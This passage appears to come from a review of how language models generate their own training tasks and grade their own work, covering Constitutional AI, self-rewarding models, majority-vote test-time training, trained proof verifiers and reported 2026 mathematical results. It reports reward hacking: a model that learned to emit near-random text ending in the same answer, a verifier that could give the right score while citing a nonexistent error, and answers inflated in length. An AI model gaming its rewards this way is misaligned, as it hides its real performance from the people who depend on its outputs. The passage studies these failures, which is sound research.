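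Exponential growth in the number of known theorems also doesn't guarantee improvement, because a prover could add endless sums, such as 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, without becoming a better mathematician. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of those the prover already knows in a network of theorems. If two provers each know six theorems, the one whose theorems are spread across two areas of the network can reach many more new theorems with a little reasoning than the one whose theorems are all in the same area. Chen and Li suggest a proposer that favours this kind of spread, which is a mathematical counterpart to penalising questions that need the same skills.

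### What longer runs have needed

In Go, the rules determined who won each game, an equally strong opponent kept the difficulty right, and the aim of winning made every position relevant. Systems that generate their own tasks need other sources for all three. Python and Lean can check answers, and rewards based on task difficulty can partly replace the opponent. But logic doesn't determine which theorem is worth proving next, and the longer runs have relied on people to decide that.

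The run by Bailey and colleagues lasted 200 rounds and produced over 6 billion tokens. It had a perfect checker, but its 3,323 target problems came from people's mathematics, and the researchers wrote the Guide's instructions by finding flaws in generated problems and telling it to mark them down. They expect harder targets to need a Guide that learns for itself which practice problems help.

Fresh human material also helps in the less formal loops. When $C_t$ indicated that the self-generated data was exhausted, Wang and colleagues added outside problems similar to those the model was getting wrong, which raised its average mathematics score from 53.6% to 55.7%. So far, self-generated tasks have let models get much more training out of a supply of human problems, but no language-model loop has been shown to keep improving without such a supply.

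## Can a model grade its own work?

The longest-running self-play systems used Python or Lean to check their answers. No program can check a diagnosis, a short story or a research plan in the same way. Automated rewards for these tasks therefore require something else to judge the results, and the obvious candidate is the model itself.

A model may be able to grade its own work because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Solving a hard sudoku can mean trying and abandoning many combinations, while checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. A model that judges better than it writes could pick out its best attempts and learn from them, though a model that can't find the right answer might not recognise it either.

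### Measuring the advantage of checking

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity. One model, $f$, generates answers, and a verifier, $g$, scores them. A weight $w$ then makes high-scoring answers count for more. In the simplest case, $w$ is 1 for answers the verifier accepts and 0 for the rest. If $J(f)$ is the average quality of $f$'s answers and $f[w_g]$ is the same model after this reweighting, the generation-verification gap is

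$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f)$$

For self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose it answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then checks its answers and accepts 30 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 67% are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 27 percentage points. If it had accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, 40% of the accepted answers would still be right, so the gap would be zero and training on them would not improve accuracy.

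Song and colleagues measured the gap for Qwen2 models on 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles and on trivia questions:

| Model size (parameters) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 | 13.9% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 | 41.5% | 0.3 |

When the largest model checked its own sudoku solutions, the ones it accepted were right almost three times as often as its solutions overall. Checking didn't help the smaller models, even though sudoku is a standard example of a problem that is easier to check than to solve. They apparently couldn't reason well enough to check the solutions. On trivia, no model's accepted answers were even one point more accurate than its answers overall. Song and colleagues' explanation is that a model either learned the fact or didn't, so checking adds almost nothing.

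In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' result. Davidson and colleagues showed the models the correct answer and asked whether it was right, whereas Song and colleagues had models filter answers they had written themselves. Filtering can't select the right name if the model never writes it.

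Davidson and colleagues also found that when they retrained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A model like this would reward outdated answers if it were used to judge facts.

Song and colleagues found that the gap widens with a stronger verifier and narrows with a stronger generator, whose mistakes are harder to spot. When they repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Part of the early gain in accuracy came from learning to put answers in the required format.

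### Judging against written principles

Anthropic built an early system in which a model's judgement replaced human ratings. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any answers as harmful, so they wrote 16 principles instead. One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

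The first stage starts with a model that RLHF has already made helpful. It receives a request, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and usually complies. The system then picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its answer and rewrite it. The revised answer might point out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. After four such rounds for each request, Anthropic fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers.

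In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each request, and another model picks the better one according to a randomly chosen principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these choices and 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. The rest of the process is the same as in RLHF.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. It also explained its objections instead of refusing to engage. However, the comparison somewhat favoured this assistant. Anthropic had collected the human labels under older instructions that tended to reward evasive answers, and then told the crowdworkers in the new test to prefer answers that weren't evasive.

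With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers. When the judging model reasoned before choosing, it was nearly always certain, and the assistant learned to give extreme answers. Limiting the judge's stated confidence to between 40% and 60% helped. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were usually improvements. For large models, skipping the criticism made little difference, so the method seems to depend more on the model's ability to follow a principle than to diagnose what went wrong.

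AI feedback is now a common part of training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls it a major new trend, since early studies suggest that it matches or beats human feedback on benchmarks and costs much less. People still have a lot of influence, because designers encode many of their own preferences in the principles they choose. In a variant called Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model works out the principles from human ratings.

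### Scores by round

In Constitutional AI, the reward model stayed fixed while the assistant learned. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used one model as both assistant and judge, so that the judge could improve too.

Training began with fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A separate model then wrote new prompts. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote four answers and scored each out of 5, giving one point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The best and worst answers formed a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. The improved model then produced the pairs for the next round.

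| Round | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with people's rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human examples only) | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers. GPT-4 picked the winning answers, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to get higher scores. In their own blind comparisons on 50 instructions, they also preferred the later models, which suggests that length explains only part of the improvement.

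The second column matters more for the idea of a self-improving judge. Before training on the judging examples, the model agreed with people's rankings of two answers 65.1% of the time. Training on those examples, which Yuan and colleagues had selected for agreement with human rankings, added almost 14 points. Two rounds of self-training added another 3, so most of the judge's skill came from human data.

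Mathematics barely benefited, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% after the first round to 57.7% after the third. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. They ran only three rounds and expected the effect to level off. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes a similar experiment with a Llama 3 model. In the third round of self-judged training, the win rate fell from about 22% to between 17% and 20%, depending on whether the score corrected for length. That experiment reused the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed to the drop.

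### Majority votes and confidence

A model can also judge its answers by counting how often it gives each one, without reading them. R-Zero did this with questions its proposer wrote. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did it with existing test questions, withholding the answers.

The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer serves as the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of those answers, rewarding the ones that match the label. On the 2024 AIME, this raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. On 500 MATH problems, the method worked almost as well as training on the true answers. The trained models also did better on a single attempt than the original models did by majority vote, because the votes became more accurate as the model improved.

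Some of this gain probably came from behaviours the model already had, which almost any training would have strengthened. The same Qwen model had gained about 21 points on the MATH problems from random rewards, compared with 37 in this experiment. Llama 3.1 8B improved less, from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME, and one Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero.

The danger is an error that most attempts share. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers there are from 10 to 50, including both ends. The answer is 41, but it is easy to subtract 10 from 50 and forget to add 1. Of eight attempts, five say 40, two say 41 and one says 39. The vote makes 40 the label, and GRPO calculates these advantages:

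| Answer | Attempts | Advantage with the vote as label | Advantage with the true answer as label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 41 (correct) | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 39 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

Training on the vote teaches the model to say 40 instead of the true answer, 41, and rewards 41 no more than 39. If training continues with this label and a penalty weight of 0.5 for drifting from the starting model, the formula from the earlier toy case shows that the share of attempts answering 40 eventually rises from 62.5% to 92%, while the share answering 41 falls from 25% to 5%. More votes wouldn't help, because they would only measure more precisely which answer the model gives most often.

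*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how outside tools can break this cycle by checking the answers and overruling a wrong majority answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the majority is more likely to be wrong on complex tasks, where a model may have a systematic bias.

A wrong label does less damage when the model's wrong answers are scattered. If the label is wrongly set to 40, wrong answers other than 40 still correctly get a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because the model was right only about 13% of the time, so giving every answer zero would have been correct for about 87% of them. And when the label is wrong, every answer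 that earns a reward is also wrong.

TTRL helped little on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where scores changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points in the main tests. This may be because GPQA is multiple choice. Each question has only three wrong options, so errors are less scattered and can easily form a majority.

Other methods reward confidence directly. At each token, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and their entropy $H$ measures how uncertain it is. One such reward for an answer $y$ of length $|y|$ is

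$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The model gets a higher reward when its choice of tokens has lower entropy. A 50–50 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 90–10 choice has 0.47 bits and so gets a higher reward. This method works without a final answer to vote on, but it rewards a wrong response as much as a correct one given with the same confidence.

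### When internal rewards break down

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes for much longer. When they used problems from MATH or past AIME contests, the model's best scores on new problems were about double the base model's and roughly matched those from training with the true answers. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the model peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then deteriorated, whereas training on the true answers kept improving it gradually.

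As accuracy collapsed, the model's reward suddenly rose. The model had begun writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This strategy earns the maximum reward, because the vote is always unanimous if every attempt at every question ends in "1". It is a form of reward hacking that doesn't require a flaw in a checker, since the system rewards agreement itself.

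Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, when accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers starts to fall. This works, but someone has to supply those answers. Self-play can use Python as a safeguard instead. Pu and colleagues found that rewards for agreement stayed stable as long as the system ran each new program and rejected the unsuitable ones.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better internal reward would solve the problem. Performance rose and then fell with every method, whether the reward was based on votes or on confidence. Adjusting the training settings didn't prevent the collapse, and its timing depended mainly on the starting model. The paper's mathematical analysis attributes this pattern to the way all these rewards strengthen the model's preference for the answers it already favours.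 That helps if the answers it is more confident in are usually right, and does harm if they aren't. In the counting example, the same training would have raised the share of correct answers from 62.5% to 92% if most attempts had been right at the start.

He and colleagues still see uses for internal rewards. Training on a small set of problems avoided collapse, even when the model's most common answer to every problem was wrong at first, so a model could safely adapt to a particular test or specialised subject. The number of steps before collapse also predicts how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers, which gives developers a test of a base model that takes little compute. For larger-scale training, the researchers suggest rewards that don't depend on the model's own preferences, such as those from predicting text that people have written or from checking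 solutions to problems that are much harder to solve than to check. In a preliminary experiment, rewards from checking led to steady improvement without collapse.

Researchers have since developed ways to catch bad votes earlier. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey from August, describes TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers seem to be disappearing from the votes. The survey notes that the reward still comes from the model's own answers, so agreement among them doesn't independently guarantee that they are correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper from November, says there is still no formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable, which makes better methods harder to design.

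### Training a model to check proofs

Counting votes ignores the reasoning behind an answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find flaws in that reasoning. They worked on proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, which Lean can't check. An answer key doesn't help much either, because many proof problems have no final answer, and when there is one, a model can reach it by faulty logic.

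When Shao and colleagues asked their proof-writing model to assess its own proof, it tended to label the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier could easily find errors, so they had to teach it to check its own proofs.

They collected 17,503 proof problems from online contest archives and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of a proof and predict its score. If the expert's score was $s$ and the verifier's was $s'$, the verifier earned

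$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This left a loophole, since a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while reporting an error that wasn't there. Mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses, and the team used these scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported errors are real and justify the score. The verifier's reward became $R_{\text{score}}$ multiplied by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in predicting proof scores. The meta-verifier also measured that quality, so the rise partly reflects the verifier being trained to score well with it.

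The proof writer then trained with the verifier as its source of reward. It had to submit a proof and an assessment of that proof, and it earned

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof, and the other term rewards an accurate and well-founded self-assessment. Suppose the proof is worthless. If the writer says so and correctly explains why, it earns 0.24, but if it claims the proof is perfect, it earns nothing. With a half-right proof, honesty earns 0.62 and overclaiming earns at most 0.50. The best strategy is to find the flaws and fix them before submitting, which can earn the full reward of 1.

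As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder for both the verifier and the mathematicians to find. Shao and colleagues therefore used more computation for checking. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every error it reported. If enough analyses found a confirmed error, the proof received the lowest score those analyses had given. If no reported error survived checking, it received a 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. The method relies on the fact that confirming a reported error is easier than finding it. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert judgement.

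The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It used a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then refining the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so these scores don't depend on the model's grading of its own work.

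DeepSeekMath-V2 is the best evidence here that a model can learn to grade its own work. But it learned from expert scores, and mathematicians largely agree about what makes a proof valid. Nobody could score essays as reliably, and a second judge can't confirm that a story is dull the way it can confirm that a step in a proof doesn't follow.

### Written criteria for open-ended work

In fields without such agreement, developers can break a vague judgement into a rubric, a list of specific criteria. A rubric for advice about chest pain might give 5 points for telling the patient to seek emergency care, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for clear language. If a judging model finds that an answer meets every criterion except listing warning signs, it gives the answer 7 out of 10, or a reward of 0.7.

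Self-Rewarding Language Models used an early general-purpose rubric, a five-point scale, and its results show how much the wording matters. Yuan and colleagues' model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time when the prompt told it to add up points for separate qualities. Agreement fell to 26.6% when a different prompt asked it to place each answer in one of several quality levels.

In medicine, developers can combine this kind of judgement with a definite answer. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, rank each group of answers by correctness first. They then order the correct answers, and separately the wrong ones, by scores from a learned model that judges the reasoning. In a group of $G$ answers, the one with rank $\rho$ gets an advantage of

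$$A = 2 - \frac{4(\rho - 1)}{G - 1}$$

In one group of six answers, a wrong answer had the best reasoning score but ranked fourth, behind three correct answers, with an advantage of −0.4. Ranking by reasoning score alone would have given it an advantage of +2.

Pronesti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice medical questions. Its average accuracy on medical tests rose from 60.0% to 62.7% with rewards for correctness alone, and to 65.2% with their method, which adds a learned judge's score for reasoning but gives correctness priority. On another task, assessing whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results, the reasoning score helped only when combined with the correctness reward. Accuracy was 57.7% with correctness alone, 54.7% with the reasoning score alone and 59.5% with both.

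For writing and advice there is usually no definite answer to put first, and majority voting fails too, because two good stories needn't agree on anything. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, instead reward the shape of a model's reasoning. Their system groups similar reasoning steps, such as planning or checking, and links two groups whenever the model moves directly from one to the other. The reward is

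$$\tfrac{1}{2}C + \frac{1}{1+L}$$

where $C$ measures how often a group's neighbours are linked to each other and $L$ is the average number of links between two groups. Three groups that all connect to one another earn the maximum of 1. Three in a line earn 0.43.

On WildBench, a test of open-ended tasks, this training raised average scores by 30% to 35%, a larger gain than from DPO, a method that needs labels showing which answers are preferred. Yet the reward doesn't measure whether the answer is true, useful or well written. The training probably brings out better habits that the model already had, much as random rewards did for Qwen models in mathematics. The model here was also a Qwen, so tests on other model families would be valuable.

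Research as a whole is harder to score than a single trial. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues report that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. A rubric can be used to check whether a paper states its methods and limits, but it can't replace repeating the experiment. It also can't determine which questions deserve study, a problem Chen and colleagues treat as separate from verification.

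### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over?

Developers might not need a judge for every task if training on mathematics and code also improved writing and advice. DeepSeek R1's training gives rough evidence that some of the benefit carries over. The stage that concentrated on checkable reasoning raised the model's win rate for general answers by about 6 points, while the final stage, which added learned rewards that targeted helpfulness directly, raised it by more than 25.

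Gains in following general instructions also seem to carry over only weakly to mathematics. The models in Self-Rewarding Language Models got better at general instructions but slightly worse at GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. SARL improved both mathematics and open-ended answers, but in separate training runs, so it doesn't show that training on one helps the other.

The most encouraging result comes from medicine, where Pronesti and colleagues report that the gains from their multiple-choice training transferred to open-ended questions graded with rubrics. The two kinds of question draw on much of the same knowledge, so they are more alike than algebra and fiction. The result suggests that developers could look for checkable questions within each field instead of relying on mathematics and code to improve everything.

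## Have these systems gone beyond human knowledge, and with how much human input?

Researchers often describe systems as trained with "zero" data or without human knowledge, but they mean different things by this. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess, shogi and Go, learned from no human games or text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received no worked solutions after pretraining, though people had written most of its questions and answer keys. Zhao and colleagues call their method Absolute Zero because the model received no outside tasks or answers after pretraining, but its pretraining used an enormous amount of human code and text.

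| System | Pretraining text | Problems | Checker | Prompts | Hand tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | None | Its own games, in three games that people chose | Rules of the game | None | Design of the network and search |
| AlphaProof | Yes | About a million human problems, translated into Lean by a model | Lean | Contest problems translated by hand | Training on human proofs before self-improvement |
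| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 14.8 trillion tokens | Mostly human | Human answer keys and tests | A template asking for reasoning, then an answer | Reward for format, longer answers allowed partway through |
| Absolute Zero | Yes | Its own, starting from one trivial program | Python | Instructions for each type of task | Three task types, difficulty reward, penalties for bad format |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Yes, then reinforcement learning on Lean proofs | 3,323 problems from human sources, plus its own variations | Lean | Scoring instructions refined by hand | Examples to fix the Guide's format, length penalty, one banned command |

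The last row is the method of Bailey and colleagues, who added a Guide to score the proposer's problems. Their work shows how much human input a self-play run can involve. They drew 5,000 problems from a collection of mostly human-written mathematics, from grade school to undergraduate level, that a model had translated into Lean. GPT-5 mini then removed the problems that a translation error had made unprovable, leaving 3,323. The prover had specialised so heavily in Lean that, when asked to act as the Guide, it followed the required format only 54.7% of the time. Fine-tuning it on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini raised that to over 99%. The researchers also read generated problems to refine the Guide's instructions. When they noticed the solver getting stuck in infinite loops with a Lean command called "try", they stopped rewarding any proof that used it.

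The result is real, but "self-play" describes only part of the process. Repeating it in chemistry would require a chemist to read the generated problems.

Pretraining is usually the largest human input, and it affects how well self-play works. Zhao and colleagues ran self-play on two 7-billion-parameter models from the same family, a general model and one specialised in code. The coding model started 3.6 points behind in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Both models went through the same self-play, so the coding model's larger gain came from what it had learned beforehand.

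How far a system can go beyond human knowledge depends more on the kind of human input than on the amount. AlphaProof used far more human material than AlphaZero, but both could be rewarded for something entirely new, because the proof checker Lean can verify a new proof and the rules of chess determine the result of any game. An answer key, by contrast, covers only problems that someone has already solved.

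### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero was better at chess than people. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a program already far stronger than any human player, it won 155 and lost 6. But this doesn't show that it had gained new knowledge. It might have played familiar ideas with fewer mistakes, which is roughly what the low-temperature chess imitators did.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero's network that chess players didn't have, and then see whether top players could learn them.

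The researchers began with the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers that it computes for each position. AlphaZero's search considers many lines of play and rejects most of them. The researchers looked for a weighted sum of a few of these numbers that was higher along the line the search chose than along the lines it rejected. Suppose the activity is (3, 1, 5) on the chosen line and (3, 1, 2) on a rejected one. The first two numbers are the same on both lines, so the sum would leave them out and use the third. If the same weights work across many positions, they probably correspond to something that influences the program's choice of moves.

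Most such weightings are useless to a person, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if the student then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions. To test whether a concept was new, they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on games between people, and kept the concepts that AlphaZero's games captured better.

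Four top grandmasters then each tried to solve puzzles built from the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to more puzzles of the same kind, and attempted new ones. All four did better after studying the solutions.

Four players is a tiny sample, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The novelty filter also can't rule out that a grandmaster had already had the same idea. Many of the concepts combined familiar chess ideas in unusual ways, so they may look more like new judgement than new facts. Still, this is the most direct evidence that a system trained without human examples learned something that experts lacked and could use. People rarely check whether experts can use what a system has learned, but a system that exceeds human knowledge doesn't add to it unless someone can extract what it learned.

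### A learning rule that people didn't design

People designed GRPO and nearly every other learning rule described so far. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025), Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead let a machine find the rule, which is known as DiscoRL.

Their method has two levels of learning. At the lower level, many agents play video games. At the upper level, a separate network takes in an agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for the agent's choices and predictions. The agent adjusts towards those targets, so the network has the same role as GRPO's formula. The researchers then adjust this network so that agents go on to earn more reward, and repeat the process across a large population of agents.

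The agents also make some predictions whose meaning nobody specified. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer chooses what an agent predicts, such as its future score. Here the upper network could use the extra predictions for anything that helped. They carried information about coming events, such as large rewards, that the standard predictions captured less well.

The rule discovered on 57 Atari games did better on those games than every existing hand-designed rule. It also beat several leading algorithms on games not used to discover it. A version discovered on a broader set of 103 environments did even better on unfamiliar tasks. The results on unfamiliar games and tasks matter because a rule that only worked on Atari might have been tuned to Atari.

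The rule was discovered without human text or examples of human play. But people had made the games, whose scores provide an exact reward, and the researchers chose the form of the network and kept a few standard predictions. They also guided the search by calculating how small changes to the rule would affect later rewards. The rule is a large set of parameters rather than a short formula, so other researchers can run it more easily than they can learn from it.

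### Three mathematical results from autumn 2026

AlphaZero and DiscoRL used no human text, and both worked in games. In October and November 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model. Many answer decades-old questions, and many come with Lean proofs.

One problem concerns polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. Getting from one corner of a cube to the opposite corner takes three steps along its edges, which equals its 6 faces minus its 3 dimensions. In 1957, Warren Hirsch asked whether getting between two corners of a polytope with $n$ faces in $d$ dimensions ever takes more than $n - d$ steps. Francisco Santos found one that does in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only about 5%. His example left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed polynomial in $n$ and $d$.

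The conjecture is false. For any power someone picks, some polytopes need more steps than it allows. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the result remarkably strong because it holds even if a step can jump between any two corners of the same face of fairly high dimension. It also rules out a polynomial-time version of the simplex method, a standard way to solve optimisation problems, as long as the method only moves from corner to corner. Practical software, such as scheduling programs, won't slow down, because it uses other techniques too and the smallest polytope in the construction reportedly has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions.

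People had tried hard to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The mathematician Gil Kalai ran an open online collaboration on it in 2010 and another on the sunflower conjecture, a problem about overlapping sets, in 2015 and 2016. OpenAI's papers of November 24 resolved both conjectures, as Kalai (2026) recounts in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Before then, according to Huiberts, experts disagreed about whether the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was true, and most wouldn't have bet either way.

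Another result concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. Since 1965, the standard method has needed about $N \log N$ operations for $N$ samples. In October, OpenAI released a slightly faster method, although Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, notes that it is faster only in a very theoretical sense. In November, the model found nearly the exact answer for circuits that build the transform out of weighted sums:

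$$\text{operations needed} \approx N\sqrt{\log N}$$

For a million samples, $\log_2 N$ is about 20, so the largest possible saving is a factor of about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that real programs won't save even that much, because the count leaves out the work of moving data, which dominates in practice, and the constants in the circuit may be awkward to compute with.

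The harder half was proving that no circuit can do better. Earlier proofs of this kind relied on restrictions, such as Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 assumption that no constant in the circuit was larger than one. The new proof doesn't need that assumption. Within a day, a blogger had rebuilt the Lean version on a home computer in about four hours and found no gaps or added axioms. The check failed when the blogger changed the power of the logarithm in the statement.

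The result that most surprised specialists is about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with $n$ rows takes about $n^{\omega}$ operations for large $n$, and the question is how small $\omega$ can be. The school method has $\omega = 3$, so doubling the number of rows takes 8 times as much work. Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that 7 times as much work is enough, which gives $\omega \approx 2.81$. OpenAI's model proved in October that $\omega$ is at most 9/4 and in November that it is exactly 9/4, so doubling the number of rows takes about 4.8 times as much work.

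Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that $\omega = 2$. He doubted it, but hadn't expected that proving otherwise would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. In a similar earlier case, the prevailing belief for decades was that a square grid is essentially the best way to place points so that many pairs are exactly one unit apart. OpenAI describes how an internal model disproved this, and how outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

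These cases are good evidence for Silver and Sutton's point about prejudgement. If a developer had trained a model on experts' opinions of which approaches looked promising, an attempt to prove $\omega > 2$ would probably have scored badly, whereas a proof checker tests only whether the proof is valid.

These results also show that a system that starts from human text can find and prove things no person knew, in areas where people had long searched. People still contributed the questions, the definitions and much of the theory. The Fourier paper credits a 2023 improvement by Josh Alman and Kevin Rao, as well as constructions by online contributors that autumn.

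### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

OpenAI's publications don't show whether reinforcement learning produced these results, although proofs are the ideal case for automated rewards. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI's October announcement, attributes the results to an "internal frontier model" and doesn't explain how the company trained it.

The company did publish ten summaries of the model's reasoning, statistics on how many problems it attempted, and estimates of the computing it used. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. This surprisingly low figure suggests that the model didn't find these proofs by making millions of blind attempts, though it excludes the computing used on problems the model never solved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch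 Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that for the Hirsch result OpenAI didn't reveal the computing used, the instructions the model received or how far people steered it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the October papers, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", so the results above are limited to those with Lean proofs.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The company started its agents after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and the agents reached a proof about 88 hours later. A different OpenAI model then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

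The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had their own breakthrough in August. They had kept all their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In an account quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, but he got no answer when he asked again about training.

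That isn't evidence that the drafts were in the training data, but nobody outside the company can measure how much human input went into this proof. Even the rumour was a small input, because it helps to know that a problem can be solved.

OpenAI would have to compare the base model with the finished one on the same problems, with the same number of attempts, to find out what reinforcement learning contributed. Otherwise the results could be due to a larger or better pretraining run, more computing when answering, or the way the agents work together.

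The mathematical results also don't refute the sceptics of RLVR, who think it mainly makes a model's occasional successes reliable. For example, a base model might prove an open conjecture once in 100,000 attempts, and the trained version once in 10. The sceptics would say the training added no new ability. But the base model would already have gone beyond human knowledge, because it could combine methods from thousands of papers in a way nobody had tried. RLVR could therefore be limited to what the base model can do without being limited to what people know, even when the base model learned almost entirely from people.

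### Inventing a training method

Models have done much worse at some research that people find easier than the Hirsch conjecture. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether a model can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the model has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested models ran their own experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

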